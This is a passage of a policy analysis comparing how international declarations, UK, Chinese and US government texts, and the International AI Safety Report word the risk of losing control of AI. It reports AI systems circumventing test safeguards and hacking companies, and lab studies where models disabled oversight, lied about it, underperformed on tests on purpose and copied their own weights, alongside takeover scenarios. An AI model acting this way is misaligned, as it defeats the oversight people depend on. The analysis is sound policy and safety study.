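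The omission of wording on control disappointed people who worry about advanced AI. In *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, a Bloomberg opinion column, Olson found that the statement's 799 words were mainly about economic opportunity. She quotes Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. He called ambiguous pledges "a step backwards" and thought the summit should at least have addressed the concerns in the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that governments had commissioned. Its first full edition had come out the month before.

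The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) counts 58 countries among the signatories, including China, France and India, and also mentions the EU and the African Union Commission. Olson gives a total of 60, perhaps because she included those two bodies.

The United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign, apparently for opposite reasons. JD Vance, the American vice-president, complained at the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry. A British spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the text, but that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to the Kenyan newspaper The Standard. A country's refusal to sign is therefore a poor guide to whether it doubts the danger.

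India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The day before the declaration was due to be released, the Indian minister for information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that there was "huge consensus" on it. He said officials were "just trying to maximize the number" of countries endorsing it and that he hoped for more than 80, the American news site Common Dreams (2026) reported. Rishi Sunak, by contrast, had pressed for stronger wording before the Bletchley summit. Each additional government can object to a phrase, so a host who wants many endorsements has a reason to avoid disputed descriptions of risk.

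Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, told the same summit that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". He was objecting to international authority over AI, not to a description of what AI systems might do. A government that shared his view could still sign a declaration that set up no such authority. It could also fear losing control of AI but prefer to deal with that risk domestically.

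### Language at the United Nations

Leaders at the Seoul summit welcomed a UN General Assembly resolution, recently adopted by consensus, entitled "Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development". They credited it with strengthening "the global understanding on the need for safeguards for AI systems". This description doesn't name the danger that the safeguards should address, which could be biased hiring software or systems that nobody can stop.

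UN officials and scientists, who do not need every member state to approve each sentence, have been plainer. In New Delhi, Secretary-General António Guterres said the goal was "to make human control a technical reality—not a slogan". In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, set up by the UN the year before, released a brief on AI safety and "risks from loss of human control", according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The panel called for new safeguards because the existing ones were "unravelling", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Guterres urged staff of AI companies and safety institutes to take part in the panel's work, so the phrase now has official use at the UN. However, the brief is the work of an expert body and does not record what states have agreed.

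### The call that Finland and Norway began

On 21 September 2026, the day the panel's brief came out, Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a joint declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, at UN headquarters in New York. It carries 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister.

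The leaders begin with benefits, as governments did at Bletchley, and then write that the rapid development of frontier models "poses serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed". "Poses" is about as firm as the Bletchley statement that safety risks "arise" at the frontier, and firmer than the "may arise" that governments used there for misuse and control problems, but the leaders apply it only to development that is not appropriately managed.

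The next sentence has no counterpart in the earlier texts. "Recently we have seen capable AI systems circumventing testing safeguards", the heads of government write, adding that the systems also exploited vulnerabilities and got into real-world systems without authorisation. They report these as events, without "could" or "potential". Two years earlier in Seoul, ministers had listed "safeguard circumvention" among the things a model might one day do. As background, the Straits Times reports that OpenAI had said in July that its agents left a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during testing.

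The leaders say less about what such behaviour could lead to. They do not mention deception or replication, use the word "misalignment", or explain why a system would break out of a test. They attribute the wider warning to scientists and executives, who say that development "could outpace our ability to manage emerging risks". Some warnings that month were far starker. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said publicly on 8 September that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance of this above 10 per cent. The declaration does not include these warnings, even as views held by others.

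The declaration then states that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." The word "remain" implies that AI is under control today and that this could end. Like "human intent" in the Bletchley declaration, the sentence does not specify which humans, so a company or a dictator directing their own model would satisfy it. The President of the Republic of Finland's announcement of the call, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), is broader, stating in Finnish that the aim is to keep the most advanced models under the control of *ihmiskunta*, humanity. After Bletchley, a reporter added "humanity" to a text that lacked it. This time one of the two offices behind the declaration added it, in its own announcement, whose wording the other 20 signatories did not have to approve.

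"Control" also has two meanings in this text. In the sentence just quoted, it means people's power over AI systems, but in the title it could equally mean governments' power over companies, as in "arms control". The three demands that follow are mostly about the second meaning: mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and perhaps an international institution to set standards and verify that companies or states meet them. Støre compared that institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). A signatory could support outside inspection of AI companies for reasons largely unrelated to misalignment, such as cybersecurity.

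The call states part of Carlsmith's fourth premise. It describes systems gaining access that nobody authorised, but not damage on anything like the scale he specifies. It also implies something close to the first premise, at least that companies can now build systems capable of this. The leaders say states should meet when AI reaches certain capability thresholds, but do not define those thresholds. They do not mention incentives, the difficulty of alignment, or whether a loss of control would be permanent.

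The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at the launch (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Germany, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed. A day later, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme to control" AI (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). Trump was using "control" in its second sense, government power over the technology. Like Kratsios, he was rejecting an institution, and his remark does not show what his government thinks about systems that escape their operators.

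American and Chinese officials held their own talks on 20 September and pledged further discussions on AI safety, the Straits Times reports. After Trump and Xi Jinping met later that week, the two governments gave the resulting exchange different names. Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026). The American name at least suggests systems more capable than people, which bears on the first premise, while the Chinese name would suit talks on any aspect of AI.

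### The Paris Call of November 2026

France returned to the subject on 9 November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants, many by video link. The resulting text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), opens by stating a shared responsibility to build advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". In the version published as the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories then call responsible development and reliable AI systems "unprecedented drivers of economic, scientific, and social progress".

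Further on, the signatories commit themselves to early warning systems for "serious cyber and AI control incidents", a phrase quoted in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. An "incident" is more definite than an "issue" because it happens on a particular day and somebody can report it. But "AI control incidents" is as impersonal as the Bletchley phrase. It leaves out who had control, who lost it, and whether the AI system did anything to cause this. The signatories also leave "serious" undefined in the phrase, so companies could disagree about which events to report.

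The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color summarises the French presidency's account in *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). According to that account, evaluations of advanced models will pay special attention to malicious use, in cyberattacks or with nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and to scenarios of losing control over AI systems. The account separates misuse from control, as Bletchley did, but uses the blunter term that British officials had used before that summit. The phrase covers only control over AI systems and does not mention losing control of the world.

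Two other expressions concern the scale of the harm. The signatories want "to prevent cascading systemic risks", a phrase quoted in BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. "Cascading" suggests one failure setting off another, as in a banking crisis. The signatories also want laws that protect citizens in case of "large-scale damages", and they want governments to clarify who would be liable, including for harm that crosses borders. Such damages are serious, but a court could award compensation for them. Clearer liability rules would not help if humanity had permanently lost power to AI systems, as in Carlsmith's fifth premise.

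Six states signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Global News also counts Japan, but neither BetaKit nor the German agency report *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen* (dpa-AFX) lists it as a signatory. According to dpa-AFX, the leaders of Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting, as did the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, but the list of participants included no official EU representative. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which may help explain Japan's absence from the signatories.

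Ten AI companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. Google and Meta did not. The companies' signatures matter for the wording because a developer that signs has to accept a description of what its own products might do. A company's lawyers might prefer "AI control incidents" to a description of its models evading human oversight, though no account of the drafting confirms that this happened.

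### What the wording follows

The table compares the main phrases, with the Bletchley Declaration as a baseline. The last two columns apply to the phrase shown unless the entry mentions another sentence.

| Date and text | Phrase | Severity word | Is AI the actor? | Premises stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Bletchley Declaration | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | "Catastrophic" | No | None |
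| 21 May 2024, Seoul Declaration | "the broad range of risks from AI" | None | No | None |
| 22 May 2024, Seoul Ministerial Statement | "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" | "Severe" | Yes | 4, as a possibility |
| February 2025, Paris summit statement | "the risks of AI to information integrity" | None | No | None |
| 21 September 2026, Finland–Norway call | "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control" | "Serious" | Yes, in the sentence on recent events | 4, in part: the behaviour but not the damage |
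| 9 November 2026, Paris Call | "serious cyber and AI control incidents" | "Serious", "large-scale" | No | None |

The fourth premise appears in May 2024, disappears in February 2025, and partly returns in September 2026, so the wording does not grow steadily more explicit. The terms for severity become milder. "Catastrophic" appears at Bletchley but in none of the later phrases, and "severe" gives way to "serious". In 2026 leaders were therefore more definite about what AI systems do but more modest about how much harm could follow, possibly because they were now describing real incidents, which had been alarming but had not killed people on a large scale. At Bletchley, governments had no such incidents to draw on and could only describe what might happen.

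The host clearly has some influence. Britain wanted loss of control on the agenda at Bletchley and co-chaired the Seoul summit. France used its 2025 summit to attract investment, with Macron announcing €109 billion for AI, and the resulting text was mostly about opportunity. But France also hosted the November 2026 meeting, and that text does mention control. Macron was president both times, but the purpose of the meeting had changed from promoting AI to discussing its dangers, and he now wrote of real risks to collective security.

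The differences in wording are harder to explain by who signed. The ten countries in the Seoul Declaration named no risk at all, while the 27 behind the ministerial statement accepted the most explicit sentence of the series, although a smaller group might be expected to agree on bolder language. China's participation does not explain the differences either. China signed both the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions control, and the 2025 Paris statement, whose safety paragraph does not. It did not sign the Seoul Declaration, which is as vague as that paragraph. Australia and Germany signed all of the first five texts in the table, despite their widely varying levels of detail.

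The two 2026 texts allow a closer comparison, because five of the six states in the Paris Call had signed the Finland–Norway call seven weeks earlier. In September their leaders wrote about AI systems circumventing safeguards, and in November they agreed on a phrase about incidents in a text that AI companies also signed. The five governments could evidently accept either wording. The texts differed in their hosts, other parties and purposes, and a text about reporting needs to name what is to be reported more than it needs to explain the cause.

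Recent events are the influence most directly visible in the texts. The leaders cite them in the September 2026 declaration, and Støre said, according to Anews, that he and Stubb had launched it in response to concerns from people at AI companies. But events do not explain the Seoul paragraph. Ministers wrote about deception and replication when they had no comparable incident to point to, which was one reason they asked for more data. They did have the interim International AI Safety Report, which they mention in the same statement, but the full edition did not affect the wording in Paris eight months later. Six texts are too few to separate these influences, especially as the host, the parties and the news changed from one meeting to the next.

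None of the phrases in the table addresses the third premise, that systems which stay under control are much harder to build than systems which are attractive but do not stay under control. Where governments come close to addressing it, they tend to imply that a solution is available. In Seoul, they wrote that the risks would be severe "without appropriate mitigations", and the Finland–Norway call describes them as serious "if not appropriately managed". Someone who believes that no adequate method of alignment exists yet could sign either sentence, but only by counting a decision not to build a system as a way of managing the risk. The Finland–Norway call allows that reading, although the Straits Times notes that its signatories do not openly suggest slowing AI down.

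## What single governments write without negotiating partners

On 25 October 2023, the day officials appear to have settled the text of the Bletchley Declaration, the UK government published its own papers, which went much further. Chinese and American documents that needed no other state's consent also go further than the summit declarations in places, but some are vaguer than anything signed at Bletchley.

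### The British papers of October 2023

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper written for the summit, has chapters on societal harms, misuse and loss of control. It describes two ways people could lose control. They may give it up gradually, or AI systems may act to take it, which would probably be easier if people had already handed over a lot of it.

In the gradual case, people hand decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper than human judgement or work at least as well, and because people trust them too much. A Deloitte survey cited in the paper found that 43 per cent of users of generative AI believed it was always factually correct. As the economy comes to depend on AI, taking control back becomes more expensive, and AI systems may steer society against its long-term interests without any developer intending it. Officials compare this to climate change, which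 many people can see happening but can't stop. This account differs slightly from Carlsmith's argument because it doesn't require an AI system to seek power.

The account also uses "misalignment" loosely. Officials write that organisations already deploy "misaligned AI systems", citing recommendation algorithms that spread extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients. A wrong diagnosis is normally a malfunction rather than misalignment, since the system is failing at the goal its developers intended.

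In the other scenario, AI systems themselves act to reduce human control. To do so, a system needs both the disposition and the capability to succeed against people's countermeasures. The disposition could come from a person, such as a terrorist, or someone who believes AI should succeed humanity and gives a system the goal of preserving itself. It could also come from goals that nobody intended. For this second case, officials give a short version of the full argument and cite Carlsmith's report in a footnote. They write that preventing unintended goals is an unsolved problem and "particularly challenging for highly advanced AI systems", that reducing human control would help achieve many such goals, and that a system which consistently advances its goals might therefore reduce human control without being told to.

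The paper covers the capabilities of AI systems to manipulate people, hack, and copy and adapt themselves across computer networks. The evidence from 2023 was modest. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with the help of a language model that had a built-in opinion, and they agreed with that opinion more often afterwards. Officials judged that existing systems could not significantly reduce human control and that none could yet survive and spread on its own. A catastrophe would also require AI systems to have or gain some control over, for example, military or financial systems.

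The paper contains most of Carlsmith's premises. Officials treat capable planning agents as a possibility (premise 1) and write that economic incentives to deploy AI will grow as it improves (premise 2). They come close to his comparison in premise 3 when they note that developers could make a system safer by restricting what it can do, but that this limits its performance and "may be uncompetitive". None of the summit texts contains anything similar. The second scenario is about power-seeking (premise 4). Officials attribute premise 5 to "many experts", who fear that loss of control "could be permanent and catastrophic".

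The paper is much less definite about whether any of this will happen. Officials write that many experts think the likelihood is very low, and that some believe the subject distracts from present harms. They report that some researchers doubt anyone can assess such scenarios, while others consider them the default result of current AI development. They use "many experts" for both those who are worried and those who are not, without estimating the size of either group or judging whose reasons are better. Near the end of the chapter they call catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". In the introduction, they name a different danger as the "overarching" one, that people will lose trust in AI and permanently miss its benefits.

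Officials mention extinction only in a footnote quoting a 2023 statement in which AI executives and professors said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The word "takeover" does not appear in the chapter on loss of control.

The UK government was more direct in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), written by the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence. A section headed "AI and existential risk" sets out three proposed routes to catastrophe: a misaligned system that avoids correction or being switched off, a single company whose model comes to control many key systems and then fails, and a society that becomes "irreversibly dependent" on systems it does not fully understand. The annex also includes five scenarios for 2030, which are deliberately unfavourable and not meant as predictions. In one of them, AI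 agents hijack data and computing power to complete their tasks, which would be power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense, though on a small scale.

The annex's main conclusion is that there is "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI that is misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled. A week later, the published summary of the Bletchley roundtable on loss of control attributed almost the same sentence to the participants. They may well have agreed with it, but the wording came from the host government's paper. The annex adds that many experts consider the risk very unlikely, with few plausible routes to it, and warns that many of those who think human-level AI is close have a commercial interest in saying so.

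The UK government states that the discussion paper does not represent its policy, and the annex is marked "Not a statement of government policy". A later British statement had no such disclaimer. In his annual threat update in October 2025, Ken McCallum, head of the Security Service (MI5), described potential future risks from AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", the House of Lords Library reports. He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios".

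### China's frameworks and the word *shikong*

Since 2024, China has issued three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework, its most detailed official text on the subject. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that the second version, from September 2025, showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The third came out on 14 September 2026.

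Accounts of who issued the framework vary by language. The state news agency Xinhua's Chinese announcement, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), says that the standards committee TC260 issued version 3.0 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), written for foreign readers, names "the Chinese government" as the issuer, and Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) does much the same for version 2.0. Sheehan and Singer treat the framework as evidence of what technical experts and policy advisers think. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator keeps its influence over AI policy through the committee's yearly updates. The framework therefore has more official backing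 than the British discussion paper, but it is guidance and lacks the standing of a law or a statement by China's leaders.

The Chinese word usually translated as "loss of control" is 失控 (*shikong*), which combines "lose" and "control". It is an everyday word, also used for a skidding car or an unruly crowd, and it doesn't need to specify who loses control or of what. The fifth principle in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) ends with the four characters 防范失控, "guard against *shikong*", which the official English version translates as "preventing loss of control". "Getting out of control" would be an equally accurate translation of *shikong*, but it makes AI the subject, whereas "loss of control" suggests that people had control and lost it. English readers could therefore see a difference of opinion between two texts that use the same Chinese word but are translated differently.

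The word also covers more than misalignment. In version 2.0, the committee applied it to knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, saying this knowledge could get out of control if AI made it widely available. The governments at Bletchley would have called that misuse. A reader who counts every "loss of control" in a translated Chinese text will overestimate how often the phrase refers to systems that resist their operators.

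Still, in the first version, from September 2024, the committee warned plainly that AI might in future acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans". No declaration discussed so far describes an attempted takeover as directly, and this text was issued under a government regulator. The committee kept a similar warning in version 2.0, where it also referred to loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival and development. It did not explain why a system would seek power. Its mention of self-awareness suggests a different explanation from Carlsmith's, because his argument requires a system to plan and to understand its situation but not to be conscious.

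The preface to version 3.0 is more cautious. The committee writes that AI is already showing signs of accelerating its own development, as models learn and improve themselves, and calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of technical change will exceed what humans can foresee and control. The Chinese word for "control" here is 掌控 (*zhangkong*), roughly "to have in one's grasp". It refers to the course of the technology rather than a particular system, so people could lose control in this sense even if every individual model obeyed its operator.

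Much of version 3.0 is about managing systems already in use. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* ("China's chilling AI risk warning"), a commentary on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, the document covers cases of models that deceived evaluators and refused commands to shut down. An appendix on AI agents recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, requiring human approval for high-risk actions, and withdrawing its credentials when it is retired. The commentary compares this to how an employer manages staff. These measures would limit the damage a misaligned agent could do, and would be equally useful against an incompetent one.

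OhmyNews concludes that Americans see AI risk as technology escaping human beings, while China sees it as technology escaping the order of the state and society. China's committee evidently worries about both. The risks listed in version 3.0 partly support OhmyNews's reading, since they include illegal information that threatens ideological security and foreign export controls that cut off supplies. But the preface refers to what "humans" (人类) can foresee and control, and the first version warned of AI seizing control from people, not from the party or the state.

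The Chinese Foreign Ministry used milder wording the day after version 3.0 appeared. Reporters had asked its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, about warnings from American AI researchers, including one that AI could kill all humans. He called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The English phrase probably translates *shikong*. Guo neither repeated nor disputed the claim about human deaths, and he did not describe what AI would do if it got out of control. He spent more of his answer on international cooperation and on his point that "no single country or enterprise" could solve the problem alone.

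In context, Guo's phrase could refer to AI systems, to companies racing one another, or to the technology in general. His later remarks about preventing "the abuse and misuse of AI" and keeping it "safe, reliable and controllable" do not settle the question. Other Chinese writers were using the word *shikong* for AI systems at the time. *AI接連“越界” 失控風險引發科技業警覺*, published by China Review News Agency five days after Guo spoke, describes *shikong* as a danger once familiar mainly from science fiction that recent incidents had made more concrete. In one incident, Google's Gemini unexpectedly gained internet access during a security test and broke into three companies' systems. The headline uses a weaker word for the incidents themselves, 越界 (*yuejie*), "crossing the line". That word seems right, because Gemini reportedly stopped when it recognised that the companies were real.

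### The American record

The clearest American wording is in the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which is no longer in force. President Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It required companies to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models", which it defined partly by their ability to perform tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Its three examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

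This is more specific than "issues of control" because it includes an action, evasion, and a method, deception. It also gives evasion the same rank as weapons and cyberattacks, without the extra hedging that the ministers in Seoul later attached to it. But the definition concerns what a model can do, not what it tends to do, so it does not state Carlsmith's fourth premise. The word "permitting" also leaves open whether the model deceives its operators or a person uses the model to hide something from a regulator. The order's definition, which was meant to decide which companies had to report, does not mention extinction or an AI takeover. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

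*America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the Trump administration's main AI policy paper, treats control as an engineering problem. It says the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood", which makes the systems hard to predict and so hard to rely on in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It proposes a research programme on interpretability, robustness and "AI control systems". On national security, it concentrates on cyberattacks, weapons and new vulnerabilities. The reasoning resembles the Bletchley sentence about capabilities that are "hard to predict", but the plan's stated worry is that the armed forces could not trust an unpredictable system, not that such a system might gain power.

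President Trump's remarks on AI have been inconsistent. On 14 September 2026 he compared the warnings about AI to a "global warming scam" and said the only guardrail it needed was a "strong and smart president", ETV Bharat reports. On 29 September he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported the same month.

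The title comes close to Carlsmith's first premise, since "super intelligence" normally means AI far more capable than people. The reported terms contain none of his other premises and no reference to extinction or takeover. "Internal controls" is an accounting term for the procedures a company uses to check its own work, so "control" in this accord refers to how a company runs itself. A company could have excellent internal controls and still build a system it could not switch off, although good procedures would make that less likely. The accord also had negotiating partners, though none was a state. The companies had to agree to the terms that applied to them, so they had a reason to resist an alarming description of their products.

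The table shows which premises each text contains. "Stated" includes premises given only as possibilities or as the view of some experts.

| Text | Premises stated | Premises implied | Extinction or takeover named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK discussion paper, 2023 | 1 to 5 | 6 | Extinction, in a footnote quoting others |
| UK Annex A, 2023 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | None | "Existential threat" |
| US executive order, 2023 (definition of covered models) | None | 1 | No |
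| China's framework, versions 1.0 and 2.0 | 4, without the scale of damage | 1 | Takeover, as an attempt; human survival in 2.0 |
| *America's AI Action Plan*, 2025 | None | None | No |
| China's framework, version 3.0 (preface) | 1, in part | None | No |
| Chinese Foreign Ministry, September 2026 | None | None | No |
| White House Accord, 2026 (title and reported terms) | None | 1 | No |

Governments are therefore not always more explicit when they write alone. Scientific advisers and technical committees set out the most of the argument, while a diplomat and a president's agreement with companies set out the least. In the clearest example, China's technical committee wrote of AI seizing control from people, while its Foreign Ministry wrote only of stopping AI "getting out of control".

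### The British paper beside the Bletchley Declaration

The UK discussion paper and the Bletchley Declaration are the closest thing to a controlled comparison. The British government published the paper and led the drafting of the declaration for the same summit, and the two came out within about a week of each other. They define frontier AI in nearly the same words. The declaration's draft of 16 October also included the paper's clause about AI systems seeking influence. The clause remained in the paper, which needed only British approval, but by the summit it was gone from the declaration, which 28 countries and the EU had to approve.

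This suggests that the clause was cut because other governments had to agree to the declaration. It also makes some simpler explanations less likely. British officials still thought the idea was worth publishing, and they had time to include it, since it was already in the draft. The declaration's shorter length cannot explain much either, because the clause is only about a dozen words long.

However, the texts differ in more than the number of governments behind them. Most importantly, the UK did not adopt the discussion paper as policy, so the comparison is between a paper that committed no government and a declaration that 28 countries and the EU endorsed. Had the UK written a declaration on its own, it might have dropped the clause too. The American executive order suggests that official status alone doesn't rule out explicit wording, since Biden signed a text on the evasion of human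 control days before his government agreed to "issues of control". But the order also had a reason to be specific that the declaration lacked, because it needed tasks that a company could test for.

The two British texts also had different authors and aims. Outside experts, including Yoshua Bengio, who has warned of catastrophic loss of control, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about such claims, commented on the discussion paper. Officials wrote that the paper "focuses on evidence for risks" because it was meant to explain why more research was needed. Sunak was also using the papers to prepare the public for the summit. In the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, he promised to address people's fears "head on" and to be honest about the risks. A frank paper suited that promise, whether or not any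 foreign government would have signed it.

The British government could also attribute claims to other people in its discussion paper. It could report that "some experts" fear AI systems will seek influence, add that others disagree, and take no position. In a declaration, governments speak for themselves, and a sentence about what some experts believe would have committed them to very little. The declaration is firmer on one point, because its signatories state that "there is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". The discussion paper contains far more of the argument, but it describes catastrophic loss of control as hypothetical and disputed, and the British government did not say it believed the argument.

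## "Loss of control" in the International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, governments also agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI and left its wording to the experts who would write it. The International AI Safety Report came out as an interim edition in May 2024 and as full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Each edition has a chapter on loss of control that contains far more of the argument than any declaration. But the definition of the term has changed twice, and the 2026 edition gives two definitions that do not match.

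### How the definition changed

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) describes possible futures in which "society can no longer meaningfully constrain general-purpose AI systems", "even if it becomes clear that they are causing harm". The summary applies this to AI systems in general, while the chapter narrows it to "some advanced general-purpose AI agents", which plan and act towards goals with little human help.

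The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) describes loss of control as a condition of the AI systems, where the earlier wording described a failure of society. It also adds a test of whether people could recover. The 2026 edition (Bengio et al.) keeps that test in the executive summary but changes it in the chapter.

| Edition | Place | What has happened to control | Whether people can recover it |
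|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Summary and chapter | "society can no longer meaningfully constrain" the systems or agents | No separate test |
| January 2025 | Summary and chapter | systems "come to operate outside of anyone's control" | "no clear path to regaining control" |
| February 2026 | Summary | systems "operate outside of anyone's control" | "no clear path to regaining control" |
| February 2026 | Chapter | systems "operate outside of anyone's control" | "either extremely costly or impossible" |

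The change from "society" to "anyone" affects which cases count as loss of control. Suppose a criminal group uses a powerful AI system to attack banks, and no government can stop the system. The 2024 wording covers this case because society cannot constrain the system. Under the later wording it is misuse, since the group still directs the system. A person can still cause a loss of control on purpose. The 2025 edition describes someone who instructs a system to resist all interference and ignore any later requests, presumably including their own.

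The 2025 edition also defines control, as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt its behaviour when it acts in unwanted ways. This is close to the usual official meaning.

Gradual loss of control, in which people hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back, has received less space over time. The UK's 2023 discussion paper treated it as one of two main routes to losing control. The 2025 International AI Safety Report calls it "passive" loss of control and gives it a paragraph before turning to "active" cases, in which AI systems undermine human control. Bengio and colleagues mention the passive kind in a footnote and refer readers to a chapter on human autonomy.

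All three editions list loss of control under "risks from malfunctions", separately from malicious use. The heading fits awkwardly because a misaligned system may work very well at something nobody wanted, and deliberately releasing an uncontrollable system is not a malfunction.

### Two cases that separate the 2026 definitions

Suppose an AI agent copies itself throughout the data centres of a country's largest cloud computing company. Engineers know how to remove it, but they must switch off every data centre and rebuild each one from clean backups, which will take three weeks. Meanwhile, hospitals cannot open patient records and banks cannot process payments. Regaining control is extremely costly, but the path to it is clear, so this case meets the chapter's definition of loss of control and not the summary's.

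Suppose an agent copies itself onto rented servers in several countries. For ten days, investigators cannot tell how many copies exist, and nobody has a workable plan. Then a technician notices that every copy pays for its servers from the same account. The payment company freezes the account, and the server owners shut the copies down for non-payment. The summary's definition applied during those ten days because there was no clear path to regaining control, but the chapter's definition never applied because regaining control turned out to cost little.

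The definitions differ because the summary's "no clear path" depends on what people know at the time, while the chapter's "extremely costly or impossible" depends on what recovery would actually take. Officials could apply the summary's test during an incident, but might learn only afterwards whether the chapter's test had been met. Reading "no clear path" as "no acceptable path" could reconcile the two, since a government might refuse to shut down its hospitals' computers to regain control, but it would replace a word about knowledge with one about consequences.

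The chapter is not fully consistent either. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation where recovery is extremely costly or impossible, but then write that the chapter focuses on "particularly severe scenarios" where recovery would be costly or impossible. This suggests that there are milder losses of control, which the definition rules out. They also set no threshold for "extremely costly" in money, time or lives.

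There is no published explanation for the two versions. The 2026 summary has nearly the same wording as the 2025 one, so the writers may have revised the chapter and carried the summary over. Someone who reads only the summary would leave out the cloud computing case, which a government could well regard as a national emergency.

### The capabilities a system would need

The International AI Safety Report lists the abilities an AI system would need to defeat people who are trying to stop it. None of the declarations explains how a system could do this, although the ministers in Seoul named a few methods. The report's 2025 edition has a table of ten abilities, including deception, persuasion, self-replication, offensive hacking and developing other AI systems. The 2026 table, which the report calls a selection, has seven and leaves out hacking, AI development and general research. It also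 replaces "scheming", which in 2025 meant finding ways to achieve goals by evading oversight, with "oversight evasion".

Both editions define these abilities by what a system observably does and say the terms do not imply consciousness. China's technical committee, by contrast, included self-awareness in its warning about AI seizing control. The report also acknowledges that experts do not know which combination of abilities would be enough.

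The 2026 chapter draws on more evidence than the earlier ones. In one laboratory study, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about it when questioned. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. One model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) to a new server.

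These results are stronger evidence of what models can do than of what they tend to do, because an instruction to succeed "at all costs" partly encourages a model to break rules. Bengio and colleagues also report that the models usually failed in basic ways or were detected by researchers. Agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies require before renting out computers. To cause a loss of control, a system would have to combine several of these abilities over a long period outside the laboratory.

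### Why a system might use them

Capabilities alone do not produce a loss of control, so the International AI Safety Report treats their use as a separate condition. A system might use them to undermine control because a person tells it to. The 2025 edition quotes "one founding figure in modern machine learning", who argued that AI might displace humanity and that "we should not resist succession". He would presumably reject Carlsmith's sixth premise, that the disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe.

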